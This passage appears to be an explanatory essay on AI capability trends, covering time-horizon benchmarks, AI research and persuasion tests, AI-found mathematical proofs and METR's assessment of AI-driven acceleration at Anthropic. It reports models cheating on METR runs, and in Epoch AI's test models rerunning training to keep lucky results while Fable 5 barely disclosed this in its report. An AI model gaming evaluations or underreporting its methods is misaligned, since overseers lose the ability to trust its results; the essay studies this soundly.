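A widening gap between two models is weaker evidence of a difference beyond speed than a flat curve is. If both models had the same curve and one was only slower, the gap could still widen for a while before closing. Here the ratio between them barely changed, from 3 to 3.5. These figures alone are therefore compatible with a difference mainly in speed.

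The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Ord suggests that part of the rise in METR's horizons may come from increasing spending on each task, but is most concerned about costs rising faster than horizons. Redwood Research replies that costs have risen because the tasks are longer. It estimates that a model does tasks at its 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't increased.

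The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months, and expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. The time horizons of recent models have become hard to measure. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR's estimate for that model was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

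A long horizon also doesn't mean that AI can replace someone who does jobs of that length, because most of the tasks measured have clear instructions and automatic tests. METR (2026) says that on MirrorCode, a benchmark that involves rebuilding complex programs without seeing their code, agents can now finish some tasks that would take people weeks. But METR's *Notes* also list a March 2026 finding that maintainers of real software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass another benchmark's automatic tests. That result is from older models, so the share may have fallen, but it shows how much automatic tests can miss, even in programming.

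### Equality with human researchers

Some researchers have tested whether AI can match people at open-ended research, which is much harder to score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each could use 3,000 hours of AI chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and had no internet access.

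OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time and without tricks that the rules excluded, it achieved 15%, and its method seems to have been a copy of earlier ones. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its report.

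More computing time would have made this problem worse, because every extra run is another chance of a lucky result. Two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of the original, so coming up with ideas wasn't the only difficulty.

The human standard is higher than it looks, though, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to become a paper, and most human projects don't produce one. A competent researcher who spent the same budget on a new idea might well have produced nothing. So the test shows that the models couldn't match a human success, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

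Peter Kirgis and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using whole research questions instead of a single score. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

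Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their budget for model use spent, although they could see how much remained and had instructions to use it. They dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day, often because of tests on poor or made-up data, and made no major change of direction after that. AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Running the same process a hundred times faster would have produced the same bad paper in about an hour.

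Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into early decisions. If early decisions were the problem, better instructions and software around the same models might fix much of it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on ordinary work at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand, though they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes a round held a few weeks earlier, in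 which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. This last fault matters most for the claim that superintelligence differs from us only in speed, because a model that can't distinguish better drafts from worse ones may write a thousand and submit the wrong one. People have the same weakness in fields where feedback is poor. But these are faults in particular models, and training may be able to correct them quickly. The 17-point rise from one Claude version to the next suggests this, if the two rounds are comparable.

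### Is anyone near the ceiling in persuasion?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on Kirgis's study, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people already do some tasks nearly as well as possible. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they were right, a superintelligence could persuade more people in a day than we can, but it couldn't be much better at persuading each one.

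Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against the idea that the best human persuaders are near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. It doesn't quite test the prediction, because people who give to a charity may be doing what they want with their money.

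Speed may account for part of the result. In a written conversation, an AI can recall a relevant fact and write a full reply within seconds, while a person takes longer to do both. A fair test would give the human debaters a search engine and unlimited time for each message, and keep message lengths equal. If their disadvantage disappeared, it was mostly due to speed. If the AI still won, it would have to be choosing better arguments or judging its listeners better.

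A charity could raise about as much with three canvassers as with one AI that was three times as effective in each conversation, so it may hardly matter which it uses. But if the aim is to persuade one particular person, such as a judge or a head of state, hiring two more canvassers of the same ability may not help at all.

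## AI solutions to open mathematical problems

AI has done far better in mathematics than in open-ended research. In 2026 it solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades, including the most famous, the Riemann hypothesis. People had had enough time to work on these problems. Patel thinks AI succeeds in mathematics through persistence and breadth. It can try hundreds of approaches without giving up, and it can draw on every branch of the subject, while most mathematicians know only a few. If that is the whole explanation, AI does what mathematicians do, only much faster. But some specialists think AI has produced ideas that no person was close to having.

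### How much work goes into a result

The best-documented case of AI working on a famous problem is a smaller result from August 2026. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians had already proved that at least a certain share of them do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum.

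According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks. Scientific American reported that people contributed little more than encouragement, such as telling Claude to "keep going".

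Claude wrote 31 million tokens in the two sessions, or roughly 23 million words. A person thinking in words at speaking pace, about 150 a minute, would need about 2,600 hours to produce that many, or about 15 months of full-time work. Mathematicians often spend that long on one good paper, so speed and persistence could easily account for this result.

Other results took far more work. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Even if each agent worked no faster than a person, that is about 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An AI that differed from a mathematician only in speed could therefore put eleven 40-year careers into a problem in under four days. This calculation doesn't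 show whether people would have succeeded in the same number of hours.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American in August that there was "no pathway" from Claude's methods to the full Riemann Hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that took a different route. It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day.

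The work seems to have taken about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement, whose timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach. He had gotten two quite different ideas to work together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work for the real one. Then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

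The starting point was a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation could have, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero at every solution, with each zero counting many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. But a zero counts more than once only if the polynomial's derivatives are also zero there, which makes the method hard to extend to whole numbers, because they can't be differentiated the way polynomials can.

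Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are ways of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum that covers the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand links. Alpöge gave this as one of "tens" of such moments and thought it would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He added, "what else could it be?" People's good ideas also often seem obvious once somebody has had them.

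Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann Hypothesis, said he didn't think any human had come close to finding this proof, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026). Conrey had seen only Alpöge's notes when he said this, and he expected there to be simpler ways to prove it. Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Tao's comment but says the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

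Alpöge's testimony is good evidence of how little he contributed near the end, but weaker evidence of how original Claude's steps were. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

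There may also be a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a 940-page manuscript and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can fix them, a person will have proved the hypothesis without AI, and the result Alpöge announced will be much weaker evidence that AI has ideas people can't have.

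### Short answers that people missed

Length can't have kept people from solving the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, nearly every point on it moves, but the line through the poles stays where it is. Such a line is called an invariant subspace. A Hilbert space is a kind of space that can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every reasonably well-behaved transformation of such a space keeps some smaller part of it, other than the single point zero, within itself.

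The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The proof takes five pages, which Antipov contrasts with a century of research in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself ran the formal version through three independent proof checkers. The audit notes that Anthropic credits the work to an internal Claude model, and that the company's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

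Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which starts with finite-dimensional spaces and transformations that turn everything into zero when repeated often enough. Claude joined these into larger and larger systems, making small adjustments at each stage, so that they approached a single transformation of an infinite-dimensional space. This final transformation has no invariant subspace, even though every stage with two or more dimensions must have one.

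Specialists already had some of what they needed. In 1987, Per Enflo published a paper of about 100 pages that constructed a transformation without invariant subspaces in a broader class of spaces than Hilbert spaces. But in 2023 Enflo, who had perhaps the most relevant experience, posted a preprint arguing, incorrectly, that no such transformation exists in Hilbert spaces.

The same thing happened with the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable 5 refuted in July. The conjecture, in its general form from 1939, is that if a transformation built from polynomials never flattens or folds space around any point, in a precise sense, then another polynomial transformation can reverse it. A transformation that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place is a counterexample. Claude's formula for one fits in a single social media post. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old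 Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that well-known mathematicians had published flawed proofs of the conjecture, and quotes a forum user who remarked in 2017 that "some smart undergraduate" might simply write down a counterexample. Claude's example works only above two dimensions, and the two-dimensional case is still open.

These cases partly support Patel's explanation. If many people try to prove a false statement, an AI that also tries to disprove it has an advantage that doesn't come from deeper thought. But persistence can't be the entire explanation, because blind search couldn't find even a program the length of a short sentence, as the figures for universal search showed, and five pages of mathematics are far longer. Persistence helps AI only because its guesses are already good, and better guesses are a difference in quality, even if people could learn to make them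 too.

### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Every extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so 100 variables have about 1.27 × 10^30. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that even the best method needs time that grows like 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. Hundreds of papers relied on it to argue that other problems are hard.

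OpenAI's model found a method that breaks this limit on 16 October and had a version in Lean a day later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives the same date for its own model's discovery of the core algorithm, which it made without human input. For lists of conditions that aren't too long, the new running time is

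2^(O(*n* / √log *n*))

As *n* grows, √log *n* grows too, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. But √log₂ *n* grows very slowly, reaching 10 at 2^100 variables and 20 at 2^400. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculate that OpenAI's proof does not guarantee any gain over trying every combination on any such problem that anyone could ever write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of the same general design can't beat the best existing ones below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

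AI discovered a fact about the limits of computation, and researchers absorbed it quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that simpler proofs appeared within days. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the result from 3-SAT to a general model of computers that can guess. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how to rebuild many of the lost results on a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that is still plausible. Researchers could hardly have worked so fast if the AI's proof had relied on concepts they couldn't grasp.

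The conclusion was also conceivable beforehand, since Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. He says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt "vindicated". Two companies' models reached the core idea on the same day, which suggests that existing techniques were enough to find it. It was evidently still hard to find, because people had worked with the hypothesis for more than two decades.

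### Elliptic curves

The elliptic-curve records look most like faster human work. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. If you have two solutions that are whole numbers or fractions, a line through them usually leads to a third. The curve's *rank* is the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinitely many others this way. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many such solutions.

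In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. He pioneered the technique of building a family of curves that all have fairly high rank and then searching it for members of higher rank. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches using the same technique raised the record to 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

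Mathematicians would most like to know whether the ranks of elliptic curves have a maximum. No record can settle that by itself, because a curve of rank 32 is consistent with either answer. A much faster searcher could keep breaking records for years without getting any closer to the answer, unless somebody got an idea from the new curves.

### Successes and failures

Companies announce the problems their AI solves, and failures get much less attention. OpenAI's release of 6 October is a rare chance to estimate a success rate. According to Retraction Watch, its model produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, or 9.3%, mostly with a single prompt each. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, puts the average budget at three hours of computing per question and counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, or 18%. If those 500 were among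 the 4,000, the model did better on prominent problems than on the rest, so its successes weren't limited to questions that nobody had tried to answer.

One attempt at each problem can't show whether the model would solve more of them with more time. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of being solved at each attempt, ten independent attempts would solve 62% of them. If the model could solve only 9.3% of the problems, ten attempts would still solve 9.3%, and more time wouldn't make up for the missing ability. In the August work on the zeta function, a second session succeeded after the first had failed, so one failure doesn't always mean that the model can't solve a problem.

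Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis avoids this selection problem because people had named it decades in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it, but a single problem is weaker evidence of how broad AI's ability is.

Open problems are also an unfair sample of what people can do, because they are by definition the ones people haven't solved. Suppose two groups of mathematicians can each solve an independent, random 80% of all problems. If the first group goes first, the second will solve about 80% of what is left and seem much better, though the two are equally good. So AI's success with open problems shows that its strengths differ from ours, but not that it is better at mathematics overall.

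### Following a proof and finding one

Checking a result takes much less ability than discovering it. No one had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture since 1939, but Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the new one by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Results like this fit Deutsch's theory that we can understand any explanation an AI finds, but they don't support the idea that people would have found the same answers with more time.

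No human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to Maynard, who found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A computer checked its 17 million lines, but that check doesn't explain why the theorem is true. A person who read one line every five seconds, 40 hours a week, would need more than eleven years to read them all. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Reading that version at the same pace would take less than three weeks. By contrast, researchers simplified the 3-SAT proof themselves.

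That may soon change. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explanation by 22 November, two days after the release. Bad writing can also make a proof seem deeper than it is. In August Claude helped Alpöge settle an old question about the six-dimensional sphere. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the nearly 100-page paper "so poorly written" in Quanta Magazine. Readers who struggle with such a paper haven't necessarily reached the limit of what they can understand.

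Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP in an interview carried by The Standard that he would have preferred a human to refute it. People who solve a problem can share the thinking that led them there, which he considers often more valuable than the solution. Someone who learns only the finished proof may understand it perfectly and be no better at finding the next one. He expects AI to do most of the solving from now on and people to verify and explain the solutions "until next year".

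People may fall behind even if they can understand every result. Strominger and the other physicists needed a week to work through the AI's answer to their question about gluons. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by its model on a single day. If each took a week to work through, one specialist would need about 14 years to get through them all.

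## Measurements inside AI companies, and the forecasts drawn from them

AI that can work on thousands of mathematics problems can also work on AI research. Growth models give very different results depending on how much this speeds up AI progress. Until recently, the public had to rely mostly on what AI companies chose to publish about the size of this effect. In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal data.

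### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether progress at the company had sped up, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of training runs, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models.

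Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, or roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on about two and said 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

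Even a doubling is a large speed-up. Ideas get harder to find, and much of AI's progress has come from ever larger training runs, so METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would need remarkable growth in something else. METR is confident that the computing power used for training didn't start growing faster. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

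Anthropic's public risk report in August was more cautious than the private version. It acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

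The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said the company seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

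### Where the old trend ends

Anyone who claims that progress has doubled in speed has to choose when the old pace ended. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much this choice can matter, using index scores that Anthropic published with its model Mythos Preview. If the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times. If it comes at a different model, the same kind of calculation gives 4.28 times.

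The shape of the trend is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit quite well with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before. A one-time jump, which might come from an unusually large model or a new training method, would raise the average growth rate for that year without making growth any faster the next year.

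Scores from unreleased models count against the idea that there was only a jump. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the code names METR received for them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate, 1.9, was higher because it included newer models. The increase suggests that the pace held up after Mythos, but the fact that a few extra models could cause it also shows how few data points there are.

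A late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, argued that Anthropic's old pace may have been unusually slow. Across the industry, scores on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

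If nostalgebraist is right, each company had one doubling, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice, and Anthropic's came when people were looking for signs of AI improving itself. This fits with another METR result, in which the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when staff included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

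A late start on reasoning training should produce a steeper straight line, while better AI that keeps making the research faster should keep bending the line upwards. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but most of the details are secret. The public data cover only about a year since the break, which is too short to tell whether the line bent once or is still bending.

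### Twelvefold workers in a twofold company

In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

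People can easily overestimate how much time AI saves them, even when they report it honestly. If a researcher asks AI for twenty graphs when two would have done, the researcher seems to have saved the full day it would take to make twenty by hand. But without AI, the researcher would never have made the other eighteen. Measuring productivity by the amount of code written has the same problem. Anthropic found that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

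But large gains for individuals can also be real and still shrink on the way to the final product. Say that researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and now get eight times as much code written. A common economic formula, which lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work, raises the eightfold gain to the power of one half:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

So each researcher achieves 2.8 times as much. Their ideas still need chips for testing. In a model by Greenblatt, the speed of software progress is proportional to

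(labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With the same number of chips, 2.8 times the labor makes software progress

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Eight times the code has become less than twice the progress, and nobody has exaggerated anything.

The same model gives 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 for the staff's twelvefold figure. But better software is only part of how models improve. If half of Anthropic's past progress came from larger training runs, and that half continues at the old pace, total progress is

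0.5 + 0.5 × 3.9 ≈ 2.5

times as fast. That is inside METR's range, so the twelvefold figure doesn't contradict the twofold one as badly as it seems to. The share of one half is only an illustration, and the staff's estimates are probably too high anyway.

AI help with research also takes time to affect the scores of new models. Model 4 finished training at Anthropic in September or October, so it can't have contributed much to the models whose scores METR saw in October. If AI help is growing quickly, the latest scores mostly reflect the smaller amount of help that researchers had months earlier. This is a reason to expect some further acceleration even if AI got no better, provided the extra work turns out to be useful.

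### How much of the credit belongs to chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make the models. Companies also use chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% figure is based on attributing the effect of these chips to AI.

A company whose researchers suddenly have twice as many ideas ready to test has a good reason to double its experiments too. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labor and research compute doubles the speed of progress, with 55% of the credit going to labor and 45% to chips. Tadepalli applies this to METR's 80%, which leaves 44% for AI, 36% for the extra chips and 20% unexplained. Split into factors in those proportions, a doubling looks like this:

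1.36 (AI) × 1.28 (chips) × 1.15 (unexplained) ≈ 2

On this account, AI would have sped Anthropic up by only about a third if the company's supply of chips had been fixed. If Anthropic had been unable to expand its experiments, progress would have been about 1.56 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast.

Anthropic's actual spending on experiments isn't known. Tadepalli assumes that the company spent a sensible amount and that additional chips cost the same as the first ones. If it had to pay sharply rising prices or take chips away from paying customers, it would have bought fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of extra computing rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. Anthropic's staff told METR that they were limited by ideas and computing power and no longer by writing code, which supports Tadepalli's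 view that chips matter a lot.

Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for forecasting a takeoff, because we need to know what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. If each step of an acceleration needs more chips, its speed is limited by how fast companies can get them. It is also fair to say that AI caused the whole 80%, since without its help there would have been less reason to run the extra experiments.

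### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR's estimate covers "well-specified" tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade. They add that METR thought the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Automatic grading also makes a task easy to train on. A company could therefore double its pace on the index while its models improved no faster than before at messier work, such as deciding which research project to drop.

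Such an index can miss large differences, as Epoch AI's version did between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Bot Mutiny notes that models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and a test on which the best models get nearly everything right is a poor measure of how much better the next one is. However, METR found that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in what AI does in the real world, so the index could err in either direction.

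Almost nobody outside Anthropic can check these judgments. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

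That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to state its conclusions and to complain about the redactions. Still, METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose some by criticizing redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The finding is the best published measurement of AI speeding up AI research, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

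### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other companies' figures don't all agree with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

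This is a counterexample to the idea that AI must be speeding up a company's research if it writes most of the code. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because companies use different indexes and different models, and DeepMind may have been slower to change how its researchers work.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He was using the term for AI that helps build its successors. The Indian Express uses it for AI that designs and develops its successor without human intervention, and a company could easily have the first kind without the second.

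We can call the first weak recursion and the second strong recursion. In weak recursion, people still run the research, and the pace depends partly on how fast they can read results and make decisions. In strong recursion, AI runs the whole research cycle itself. Weak recursion can speed up research a great deal, and strong recursion isn't necessarily fast, since an AI working alone might find improvements slowly or run out of them. Even with this distinction, DeepMind's two statements are hard to reconcile, because in October it denied a significant speed-up of any kind. Perhaps the benefit came mostly in the newest models, or perhaps an executive describing recent successes spoke less carefully than the report was written.

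OpenAI has published a different measure, its models' *loss* on the company's own code. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI released on 22 November, gives figures going back several years. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

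The usual scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable part of the loss by the same percentage, so each drop is smaller than the last. If the cut is 11% each time, an avoidable loss of 1 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.70. To make the loss fall faster and faster, OpenAI would have needed an enormous increase in computing power or much better methods.

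But nobody has a reliable way to convert a sevenfold change in how quickly the loss falls into a change in how quickly AI becomes more able. A model that predicts code better may be only slightly better at choosing an experiment. It's also unclear how much of the sevenfold change was due to AI. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027, which suggests that it thinks most of AI's contribution is still to come. Still, the figures make it less likely that the acceleration in Anthropic's index is only a quirk of that index.

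### Acceleration came before parity

At the time of METR's study, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR they mainly used it as an assistant, but they described "signs of life" that suggested more independent work could come soon.

A survey from earlier in the year supports the same conclusion. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd calculated that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain how good Mythos was.

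So the company's progress roughly doubled in speed, probably with a lot of help from AI, while nearly all the researchers in that survey thought AI couldn't yet do even a junior colleague's job. This is what Christiano's argument about slightly worse AIs predicts. If people wait for human-level AI before worrying about takeoff speed, the speed may already have changed by then. And the fact that AI doesn't yet equal human researchers is poor evidence that a takeoff is far away.

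A doubling of the pace of progress is still far short of a hard takeoff, and it could lead to very different futures. Suppose Anthropic did make two years of progress in the year to October 2026. The table shows how much progress it would make in each of the next three years under three assumptions, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
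|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each rise is half as large as the last | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| It doubles every year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 28 |

METR's figure fits all three equally well. METR's staff saw no evidence of a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more information, and said they weren't confident in the result. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have found no shortage of computing power for experiments because Anthropic can buy more.

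### What forecasters expected, and what they expect now

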